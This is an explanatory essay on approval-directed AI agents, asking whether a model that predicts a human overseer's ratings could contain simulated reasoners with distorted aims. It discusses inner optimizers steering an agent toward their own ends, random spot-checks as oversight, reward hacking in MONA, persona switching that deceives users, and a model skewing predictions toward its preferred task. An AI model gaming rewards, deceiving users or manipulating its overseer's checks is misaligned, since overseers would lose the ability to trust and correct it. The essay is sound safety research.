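# Imperfect simulations of a human overseer as agents with distorted aims

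## Approval-directed agents and the prediction they depend on

An approval-directed agent is a proposed AI system that chooses each action by predicting how a particular person would rate it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the design in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, now on Arbital, as an alternative to machines that pursue their own goals. Many researchers feared that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals would shape the future to fit those goals. Christiano hoped that a machine able to predict one person's judgement of one action at a time would not need a correct description of everything people want.

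The essay has two characters. Hugh is the human overseer and Arthur is the AI system. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If R(s, a) is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would settle on for action a in situation s, the rule is:

chosen action = argmaxₐ E[R(s, a)]

The expectation E averages over Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would answer. A learned part of Arthur, the approval predictor, supplies this estimate.

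### One email, three replies

Suppose Arthur handles Hugh's correspondence, and a supplier asks for another week on a delivery. Arthur has drafted three replies. One grants the week, one asks what caused the delay, and one refuses and cites the contract. For each draft, the approval predictor receives the supplier's message, Arthur's background information (earlier emails, Hugh's calendar, the contract) and the draft itself. It also receives a question, which in Christiano's version is roughly what number Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good it is.

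The predictor outputs a spread of possible answers. Suppose its input doesn't show whether Hugh has already promised the goods to a customer. It gives even odds that he would rate granting the week at 0.9 or at 0.3, an average of 0.6. The predicted rating for asking about the delay is near 0.75 whatever Hugh has promised, and the rating for refusing is 0.2. Arthur therefore sends the reply asking about the delay, and Hugh may never learn that the email arrived.

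How Hugh would rate actions matters as much as how well Arthur predicts the ratings. Christiano imagines a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Arthur believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives across. Christiano proposes that Hugh penalize a wrong crossing heavily and needless caution only slightly. If Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a fatal one and 0.995 for a detour, Arthur takes the detour, because its rating is higher than the 0.99 he expects from crossing.

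Best-of-N sampling, a version of Arthur's selection step, is already in common use. A language model writes N candidate answers, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for this that is Arthur's rule with a learned score in place of Hugh's rating. According to the guide, the gains stop somewhere beyond 64 to 256 candidates, because errors in the reward model then determine which candidate wins.

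Many reward models produce their score in a single pass, but some newer ones write out reasons first. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, built one that picks a few criteria from a list of nine, sketches possible faults in two candidate replies, rereads the replies with those faults in mind, and then predicts which one a human would prefer. Training penalises bad formatting and verdicts that disagree with the human label. It does not reward reasons that resemble the labeller's own, so such a model could learn to reach a person's verdicts through reasoning the person would never use.

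### A judgement that Hugh usually never makes

Hugh takes part only in what Christiano calls a "hypothetical rating process", which accounts for much of the design's appeal. A hypothetical Hugh can oversee any number of agents at once, spend hours on a choice that the real Hugh would make in ten seconds, and examine steps as small as which line of a chess game to explore next. Christiano also allows him assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Christiano thought a few hours of imagined deliberation much safer than a very long period, which might change Hugh's priorities.

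An approval-directed agent would consider too many plans for a real human to rate, so a learned substitute has to do the rating. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, points out that one person going about an ordinary day entertains several plans a second, and he guesses that useful AI labour would require billions or trillions of plan evaluations. He also asks what happens when the substitute "comes apart from the ground truth", but does not claim to have an answer.

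Christiano's partial remedy, described in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, is to check choices at random. Hugh actually rates a small sample of Arthur's choices, drawn only after Arthur has made them, so Arthur cannot tell in advance which ones will be rated. The rated cases then look just like the unrated ones, so a learner that does well on the rated cases should do well on the others. The email assistant might have one reply in a thousand checked this way.

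This is a real safeguard, but it tests predictions only against the rating Hugh actually gives. If the predictor is meant to estimate the rating Hugh would give after four hours of thought, and the real Hugh spends four minutes, the sample measures the wrong quantity. Sampling can also miss a rare but serious error.

### Approval, goals and imitation

A goal-directed assistant with the goal of getting the goods on time would instead send the supplier whichever reply it expects to bring them soonest, perhaps a bluff about a rival supplier. Arthur bluffs only if Hugh would endorse bluffing after thinking it over. Arthur loses some skill as a result. At chess, Christiano notes, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that are good. Arthur can therefore play only as well as the weaker of the two.

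*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a later version of this idea and cites Christiano's essay as having a similar target. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the total reward over an episode, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ and so on, where γ discounts later rewards. MONA keeps only the reward for the current step and adds an approval term, the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what follows.

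In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The approval-trained model earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the team had withheld. In a second task, which involved loan applications, the team derived approval from outcomes by letting a frozen model finish the job and using its score, and the cheating returned. The protection seems to depend on the overseer judging the action itself without seeing its results.

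MONA uses approval to train a system, whereas Arthur consults a prediction of approval at every choice. The MONA paper does not recommend the method for today's models, on the grounds that they are too weak to need it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) nevertheless includes approval feedback among its proposed mitigations.

Approval-direction more closely resembles imitation. An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and does that. For example, Christiano's *imitation and justification* describes a Go program that predicts a distribution over human moves and samples from it. An imitator answering the supplier would write roughly what Hugh would have written, while Arthur might send a reply that Hugh would never have thought of, so long as Hugh would rate it highly.

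Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, gives a case where the difference between imitation and approval-direction matters. A person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. On many natural definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. One such definition uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Measured from the robot's behaviour to the person's, the divergence is log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it always stacks slowly, because the person never does that. An approval-directed robot would stack the blocks, since any sensible overseer would rate stacking them slowly above knocking them over.

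Still, the two designs share their hardest component. Christiano (2016) observes in *How common is imitation?* that object-recognition systems already copy the people who label their images, and translation systems copy human translators. By the same reasoning, a system trained on Hugh's ratings copies Hugh the rater. One can read Arthur as imitating an unusual person who deliberates for hours before every choice. Arguments about what goes on inside an imitator therefore mostly apply to an approval predictor too.

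An imitator that samples from human behaviour tends to stay near things humans do. Arthur instead sends the draft with the highest predicted score, even if it scores well only because the predictor is wrong about it. Ryan Carey made this point in reply to one of Christiano's later posts on Arbital, warning that an optimiser could still find catastrophic actions where a sampler would not.

### What it means for a process to have an aim

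Whether an approval predictor could contain something with its own aims depends on what an aim is. A workable definition is that a process has an aim if it selects among options by their expected effect on something, across varied situations. Hugh meets this definition when he weighs three replies by how each would affect his business, and so does a computation that goes through the same weighing in his place. The computation need not be conscious, because the definition concerns only how a process selects.

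*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar account, in which a system counts as an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper's example of a system that does adapt is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If the cheese were on the left with probability 0.9 instead, and the mouse learned this, it would go left.

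Kenton and colleagues define an agent more strictly than the argument about Hugh requires. On their account, a network with frozen weights is generally not an agent by itself, because it does not adapt after training. Only the network and its training process together qualify. A simulated Hugh inside a frozen network can still have an aim in the looser sense. If it is told that the supplier is about to go bankrupt, its ratings of the three replies shift as Hugh's would.

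In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use a different criterion. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything, so it is not an optimizer. They call a trained model that does search in this way an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. An aim in the looser sense could also rest on a set of learned habits, provided the habits track effects reliably enough.

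Researchers have begun to look for aims in language models by studying both their behaviour and their internal representations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model move towards a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping start and goal, did not significantly change how well the model did, as one would expect if the goal itself guided its moves. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, which suggests that a model can have a real aim and still act in ways that don't serve it.

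Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found that 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) carry a coding model's next sub-goal before it starts writing the code. When they copied that signal from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same operation in C++. These were small sub-goals spelled out in the prompt, very different from a person's values. But the result shows that a network can represent what to do separately from how to do it.

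*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. That may be right, but the argument about approval predictors needs only that treating the simulated Hugh as having aims predicts how it will rate actions it has not yet seen.

### The problem in four steps

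Christiano saw part of the difficulty in 2014. He thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it, and he suggested making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well. He mainly had in mind Arthur's own pursuit of good predictions. A second possible source of aims is the model of Hugh:

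1. To predict what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought, the approval predictor may have to run some of that thought.
2. Whatever it runs weighs options as Hugh weighs them, and so has aims. Call it a simulated reasoner.
3. Those aims match Hugh's only as well as the model of Hugh is accurate. Where the model is wrong, the simulated reasoner has distorted aims.
4. Arthur acts on the ratings that come out, so distorted aims can change what Arthur does.

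Hubinger and colleagues present the first two steps as a possibility, writing that predicting people might require a process like human judgement, "complete with internal motives". The sharper disagreements are about steps 3 and 4.

The disagreement about step 3 is over how bad the ratings would get. Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, in the comments under his Arbital post. A predictor might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but with values or beliefs slightly different from a human's. It might then give the highest rating to an action that kills the user. Christiano replied that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to predict that they do not endorse their own deaths, and he expected approval-directed agents with small errors to fail gracefully. His reply is persuasive for gross errors,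 but less so for a subtle trade-off that Hugh has never faced, where the mistake would not be obviously absurd.

Step 4 can be read as a wea
ker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that skewed ratings sometimes give the wrong action the highest rating, which follows directly from Arthur's rule. Under the stronger one, the simulated reasoner chooses its ratings for their effect on the world outside the predictor and steers Arthur towards its own ends.

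In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject stories in which imitation learners have ambitious aims. They argue that no human has ever taken control of humanity, so a learner that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. They add that a planning subroutine inside an imitator only outputs a plan, which stays in the computer's memory unless something carries it out, and they find no argument that anything would.

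Their case is weaker against Arthur, because Arthur does carry out whichever candidate action gets the highest rating. Even so, a simulated Hugh who wanted to exploit this would first have to at least suspect that he is a simulation whose ratings determine what a real machine does.

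## When predicting a person means running part of their reasoning

Arthur's ratings can reflect distorted aims only if the approval predictor contains a simulated Hugh, which depends on how it computes the ratings. A colleague guessing what Hugh will think of a proposal might remember what he said about a similar one, apply a rule of thumb about him, or try to think it through as he would. A trained network could use any of these methods, but only some of them involve a process with an aim.

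### One question, five ways of answering it

Suppose Hugh's supplier offers lower prices for two years in exchange for letting its software decide how much Hugh's company orders. Arthur needs to predict how Hugh would rate accepting the offer if he thought about it for a few hours.

The simplest predictor looks up remembered cases. Hugh once gave 0.7 to letting his accountant pay routine bills without asking, 0.6 to letting the warehouse manager reorder stock up to a limit, and 0.3 to an office lease that renewed automatically. If the predictor weights these cases by similarity at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, it gets 0.35 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.56 without working out what would happen if Hugh accepted.

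With more ratings, a predictor could pick up surface regularities, such as that Hugh likes saving money and dislikes losing control. It might start from 0.5, add 0.2 for the saving and subtract 0.4 for the lost control, which gives 0.3. "He dislikes losing control" describes one of Hugh's aims, but the predictor only subtracts a number. If the supplier lets Hugh cancel at a day's notice, most of the reason for his dislike disappears, but the score stays at 0.3 unless earlier ratings covered cancellation terms.

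A model of Hugh's beliefs and preferences, joined to a planner, instead rates each option by its expected effects. Suppose that in the model, Hugh believes the deal saves $40,000 a year and carries a 20% chance of $150,000 in unsellable stock, and he values control at $25,000. In thousands of dollars, accepting is then worth 40 − 30 − 25 = −15, and refusing is worth 0. A short trial with a cap on orders might save 15, risk 3 and lose 5 in control, for a total of +7. Accepting is the worst option, so it gets a low rating. But if the supplier promises to buy back unsold stock, the risk terms vanish, and accepting rises to +15 while the trial rises only to +10. The planner now ranks accepting first because the effects have changed, even if no rating it learned from involved a buy-back.

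This is the first method in the range that involves a reasoner with aims, though the reasoner is very crude. It consists of a few numbers representing what Hugh cares about and a rule for comparing options, with no memories or inner voice.

A predictor could go further and reproduce Hugh's thoughts step by step. At first he likes the discount. Then he remembers a supplier who once left him with a warehouse full of garden chairs, calls his warehouse manager, and decides he would accept a trial but nothing longer. This method can capture things a tidy planner leaves out, such as Hugh giving that one bad year too much weight. The simulated reasoner can also change its mind halfway, or wonder why somebody is asking.

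The most extreme case is full brain emulation, a computer model of Hugh's brain detailed enough to run. Nobody can build one, but an accurate one would have whatever aims Hugh had at the time of the scan.

A real network might use more than one method, handling routine emails by drawing on remembered cases and an odd contract with something like a planner, or it might blend the two within a single answer. Whether the predictor contains a simulated Hugh may therefore depend on what Arthur has just asked it.

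### Why hard questions favour a predictor that reasons

Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts about a contract affect Hugh's rating. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, so a predictor trained on 5,000 ratings has seen fewer than one combination in two hundred. Remembering those cases helps only when a new contract closely resembles one of them. A formula with one number per fact covers every combination, but it gives wrong predictions when one fact changes how much another matters, as the buy-back did. A planner gets such cases right with very few stored numbers because it works out the interaction. Training that rewards accuracy over a wide range of unfamiliar contracts should therefore tend to favour something like a planner, if the network is large enough to hold one.

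Arthur's design adds to this pressure because there will be few examples of ratings that Hugh gave after hours of thought, and the actions Arthur finds may be unlike any that Hugh has rated.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) that any real predictor has limited computation and has to use it where it reduces error most. Predicting a person's random slips is rarely worth the computation. For systematic mistakes, Kulveit thinks the simplest method is often to emulate the process that produces them. Hugh's overreaction to the garden chairs is a systematic mistake.

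There is evidence, though, that shortcuts are often enough. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes associative shortcuts about other people from a causal model of what they believe and want. The causal model mattered less for persuasion as the setting came closer to natural conversation. The paper suggests that people rarely rely on such a model, perhaps because it takes so much effort. If people manage most of their dealings with each other through shortcuts, a network could probably predict most of Hugh's everyday ratings that way too. Shortcuts are less promising for predicting what he would conclude after hours of thought about an unfamiliar contract. The paper also acknowledges that learning the right associations may depend on an earlier ability to test them by intervening.

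Christiano has denied that approval-direction requires simulating anyone. When a reader took Arthur to be a near-perfect simulation of Hugh, Christiano replied that an approval-directed agent no more simulates a person than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. Arthur can forecast approval with whatever rough methods are available, much as a delivery firm's routing software forecasts traffic without modelling every driver. Christiano granted, though, that with unlimited computing power the design would come to resemble an emulation.

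The reply is effective against the idea that Arthur must contain a whole person, but much less effective against the case of the planner, which has an aim even though it reproduces almost nothing of Hugh.

### The "unexpected agents" concern

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant raised a version of this worry in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), as part of a broader case for AI designs that do not model people. They use "human model" for any learned stand-in for human judgement, and one of their examples, a model of people's yes-or-no approval, is close to an approval predictor. Under the heading "Unexpected Agents", they argue that because humans are agent-like, systems that model them are more likely to end up with agent-like parts. Predicting someone who chooses actions by their consequences can turn into a search over candidate processes, some of which will themselves choose by consequences.

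Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that a system built to predict human preferences is strictly more likely to have trouble with misaligned sub-agents. They add in brackets, without giving a reason, that they think the increase is small. One possible reason is that training on any sufficiently hard task might produce an inner optimizer, so modelling people adds only a little to an existing risk.

That reason would not apply to the simulated reasoner. A process that weighs money against control roughly as Hugh does would help a model predict his approval. It would not help a model predict the weather, although a weather predictor might develop some other inner optimizer. So the increase could be small for inner optimizers in general but large for reasoners with a slightly wrong version of one person's values.

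*Thoughts on Human Models* discusses this concern alongside a moral one, "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating simulated beings that can suffer. The first concern can arise without the second. For example, the planner with its handful of numbers has an aim, but hardly anyone would think it could suffer.

### Optimizing by imitation, or imitating by optimization

A predictor might write out Hugh's deliberation about the contract and reach a sensible answer for either of two reasons. Christiano distinguished them in 2022, in the discussion under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's case that advanced AI will probably end in disaster.

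On one account, the network has learned to weigh a contract as people do, by listing the costs, imagining what could go wrong and comparing alternatives. These steps find good options whether a person or a network carries them out, so the system optimizes because it imitates people who optimize. In Christiano's terms, the imitation is upstream of the optimization. On this account, the system's aims are imperfect copies of human aims.

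On the other account, training has produced an inner optimizer with its own objective, which might be accurate prediction or something that correlated with it during training. The inner optimizer works out what Hugh would conclude, by whatever means it has, and outputs that. The system's imitation of Hugh is a product of this optimization, whose objective need not resemble anything Hugh wants.

Christiano expected most real systems to be messier than either extreme. One participant in the discussion objected that the distinction was unnecessary, since a system that imitates an optimizer is still an optimizer. Another suggested asking directly how each kind of system generalizes and how simple its goals are. For an approval predictor, however, the distinction affects how to fix a problem. If Arthur's predictor optimizes because it imitates Hugh, a more accurate model of Hugh brings its aims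 closer to his. But if an inner optimizer has worked out how to imitate Hugh, better predictions show only that the optimizer has become more capable. Such an optimizer might also run a rough simulation of Hugh as a tool, in which case the predictor contains two sets of aims.

Christiano judged that the language models of 2022 "strongly appear" to be imitators first, because people got a model to solve a hard problem by having it imitate a person solving it. It was much harder to get the same result by constructing a situation in which the model could predict a person's behaviour only by solving the problem itself.

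The next year, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano proposed a sharper comparison between two ways of getting a forecast from a model. In the first, the model predicts how a news story will turn out. In the second, it predicts a person thinking step by step about the outcome. To the extent that the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. Christiano thought each method had its strengths, because models also have tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack. The same comparison would work on an approval predictor. It would predict Hugh's rating directly, then predict his deliberation followed by the rating, and each result would be compared with the rating he actually gives.

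### Does accurate imitation require something smarter than the person?

Yudkowsky has long argued that imitating a person exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, would be easier to build than one that imitates him so well that a scholar could not tell the difference. He adds that a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper.

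Yudkowsky applies the point to language models. If someone asks you to make up random words, you can say "morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" without effort. A predictor that gave "mongo" a 20% chance after the first three words would have to be far more capable than you are. An actress who can work out and play the mistakes you will make is less prone to mistakes than you are. People also don't predict how a flint handaxe will chip mainly by behaving like a handaxe. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if systems trained on this kind of prediction ended up thinking the way people do.

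If this is right, a very accurate approval predictor would be a capable mind studying Hugh, and its reasoning might have little in common with his. In that case, an inner optimizer would be producing the imitation.

Christiano agreed about the limit but doubted that much follows from this for systems well short of it. He compared the problem to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move before choosing your own. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random. Similarly, a language model can be useful even if it predicts people far from perfectly.

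Arthur's task also differs from predicting text. The approval predictor only has to predict a number between 0 and 1, not Hugh's next word, and many details of Hugh don't affect that number. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument as it applies to ordinary ratings, though the argument is stronger when a rating depends on a long chain of thought that could have gone differently.

### Kosoy's argument about when the inner optimizer takes over

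Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, proposed an explanation for the timing in the same 2022 discussion. Kosoy treats an imitation learner as doing something like Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a prior weight on each hypothesis about what produces the data, and raises the weight of those that predict well. The prior favours simple hypotheses, so one that takes L bits to write down starts with a weight of roughly 2^−L. The prior also excludes or marks down hypotheses that need too much computation.

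Today's networks are too small to contain a model of a brain. As they grow, Kosoy expects a stage where an accurate model of Hugh's brain is among the hypotheses but has a very low weight, because a brain takes so many bits to describe. But brains are not random, so somebody who understood evolution, culture and the energy limits on neurons could infer a good deal about how Hugh thinks without a full inventory of his neurons. A hypothesis consisting of a reasoner that can make such inferences could be much shorter than one that lists the details.

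To use invented numbers, if the clever reasoner takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the faithful model of Hugh, it starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. The faithful model would need 10,000 ratings to catch up if it predicted each one better by a tenth of a bit, and it would never catch up if the two predicted equally well.

The last step is that the clever reasoner would be an agent with goals. Kosoy bases this on her own mathematical frameworks, in which learning this sophisticated cannot be fully separated from acting for some purpose. She concludes that inner optimizers will take over before AI succeeds at any task that needs reasoning as sophisticated as inferring the properties of human brains from the wider world. She could not translate that level of reasoning into a concrete milestone, but found it very believable that the language models of 2022 had not reached it.

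Another participant replied that a learner better than gradient descent, the usual training procedure, may have a short description but still take a lot of computation to run. A prior that penalizes running time would then better predict what networks learn, and it would favour the inner optimizer much less. Kosoy answered that an inner optimizer adds little to the computation needed to emulate a brain. A third person pointed out that ordinary training does not reward an algorithm for speed once it fits inside the network.

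The step from cleverness to agency looks like the weakest part of the argument. Someone who does not accept Kosoy's frameworks could agree with every earlier step and still expect a very clever predictor with no goals in the outside world. But if Kosoy is right, the distorted Hugh is a problem mainly for systems of middling ability, and a different problem replaces it as they improve.

### What language models contain

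Language models are the best available place to look for simulated people, since they learn by predicting what people write. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a model's network that control its character traits. Turning up the pattern for "evil" or for sycophancy produces the corresponding behaviour. Of the methods above, such a pattern is closest to the formula that subtracts 0.4 for lost control, because it describes a character without itself weighing any reasons.

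Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that language models learn much more than isolated traits. They hypothesize that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. Understanding the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals should therefore let us predict most of what an AI assistant does.

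Several findings fit this view. When researchers train a model to write insecure code, it may start expressing a wish to harm people, as though training had made a malicious character more likely. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and others, who traced this change in GPT-4o largely to one internal feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. They also cite Lu and others, who found an "Assistant axis" in network activity. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI. The axis exists before any assistant training, when it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters.

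The evidence about other people's beliefs is more indirect. The base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained only to predict text, continued a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. In the continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this requires a model of what Linda and David believe, intend and desire. That seems likely, but a network trained on thousands of stories about office rivalry might also produce such a passage from surface regularities.

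An experiment with coin flips comes closer to showing an aim. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model has to do. Heads meant a probability exercise, which the model likes, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, including ones that swapped heads and tails, it leaned towards whichever result led to the task it preferred. The base model gave the two results nearly equal odds.

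So a preference affected the prediction of an event that the Assistant was not narrating. This would be worrying in an approval predictor, which should report what Hugh thinks regardless of what the network prefers. Marks and colleagues suggest that this may be because the network itself has acquired preferences, because the Assistant's traits leak into other text, or because the network has learned to expect events to turn out as the Assistant prefers.

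These explanations are part of a larger disagreement about where a model's goals come from, which closely parallels Christiano's distinction. Marks and colleagues describe an "operating system" view, in which the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the characters it simulates. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. Trained assistants mostly still behave like plain text predictors outside a chat format, which Marks and colleagues count as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming file and wrote the rest of the file.

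An intermediate possibility is that a simple learned mechanism chooses among characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It normally simulates Alice, who is up to date, but switches to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The system deceives its users even though neither character lies. An approval predictor could go wrong in the same way by switching between a cautious Hugh and a hurried one. Each might accurately represent him on some days, but the overall pattern of ratings would still be one he would never produce.

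### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

The written reasoning of newer models looks more like people at work than persona vectors do, which resemble descriptions of people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to ordinary models and to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Another language model then counted signs of conversation in the reasoning. With length adjusted for, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than that of its ordinary counterpart to pose a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift to another perspective. Such conversation was more common on harder problems and rare on simple logic exercises.

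The judging model also divided the reasoning into voices. In an exercise about rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", it found seven voices, including one that proposed alternatives and one that objected when a proposal added meaning. Kim and colleagues tested the model on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four, so its finer divisions are probably less reliable.

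The conversational style appears to help the models reason. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers amplified an internal feature for expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Accuracy on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%, and amplifying a randomly chosen conversational feature helped much less.

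These voices propose options, object and choose, so they are closer than any persona vector to reproducing thought step by step. They still fall short of a simulated Hugh, because they all work on the same problem and none represents a particular person. The study identifies voices only within single stretches of reasoning, so it does not show that any voice has an aim, which would have to persist from one problem to the next. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

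### What reinforcement after imitation changes

Christiano's 2022 judgement concerned models whose abilities came overwhelmingly from predicting human text. Developers now follow text-prediction training with a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the right answer whether or not a person would have reasoned the same way. For this reason, a later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of what pure text prediction can produce "academic in 2024".

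Kim and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text and trained it on the arithmetic puzzles, with 90% of the reward for accuracy and 10% for format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps. Self-questioning and conflict between viewpoints also became more common, although neither was directly rewarded. By step 120, the judge found two distinct characters who referred to themselves as "we". In a companion test, another small model reached 40% accuracy by step 150 when first trained on dialogues, and about 18% when first trained on monologues about the same problems.

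In these small models, reinforcement seems to have built on habits learned from text prediction, which supports Christiano's view of where the reasoning comes from. But those habits became more common because they earned reward, and the same training would have favoured a less human way of reasoning if it had earned more.

Reinforcement can also produce aims with no human source. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random settings have learned to play superhuman chess and Go with no human games to copy. The evidence for language models is mixed. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes and another in which small models seemed to learn chess puzzles from scratch. They expect much larger amounts of reinforcement training to leave more room for goals outside any persona, but did not find that their account predicted behaviour any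 worse during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

How developers train an approval predictor therefore matters. If it learns by copying Hugh's written deliberations, it probably starts out with rough versions of his reasoning and aims. If further training rewards only final ratings that match Hugh's, its reasoning can drift away from his, and developers could not detect the drift by checking that the ratings match on familiar contracts.

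## How closely current models reproduce particular people

A simulated Hugh can share the real Hugh's aims only as far as the model of him is accurate. The closest evidence on how accurate such models are comes from attempts to predict how particular people answer surveys, play economic games and rate things.

### Simulations built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to their experiences of arrest. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a widely used survey of attitudes), took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which showed how consistent their responses were.

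To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview, survey answers or both, and told it to imitate the person. They withheld the answers used to test the imitation. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the model received | Attitude questions matched | Correlation on personality traits | Average error in games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
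| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *The person's own retest* | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On attitude questions, the best simulations matched people's answers 72.8% of the time. When retested, people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the simulations reached 92% of people's own consistency. That figure overstates how well they reproduce individuals, because giving every participant the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, or 75% on the same scale, without using any information about the individual. The simulations closed 13.5 of the 20.2 points between that baseline and the retest, or about two thirds.

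Two thirds is still a lot to get from an interview and a survey. This is partly because an interview contains the answer to about one attitude question in ten and gives a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being enrolled in school, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. The model can find or infer these answers without simulating any of the person's reasoning.

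The games come closer to measuring an aim, because players trade their own money against other people's. In these games, the simulations did no better than guessing the sample average for everyone, which has an error of 0.28. Extra information seemed to make them worse, as their choices correlated with the real ones at 0.56 when the model had only demographics, and at 0.45 to 0.50 when it had surveys or interviews. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. Hugh's approval often depends on trade-offs of this kind, so I would not expect an interview with him to be enough to simulate it accurately.

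### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Researchers call a model of a real individual, built from that person's data, a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building digital twins, in which 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other topics. The twins received most of these answers and predicted the rest, which came from classic experiments on biases and a study of what people would buy at various prices.

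The score for each answer is 1 − |prediction − answer| / range, so predicting 6 for someone who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. The twins averaged 72%, while people who answered the same questions again a few weeks later averaged about 82%.

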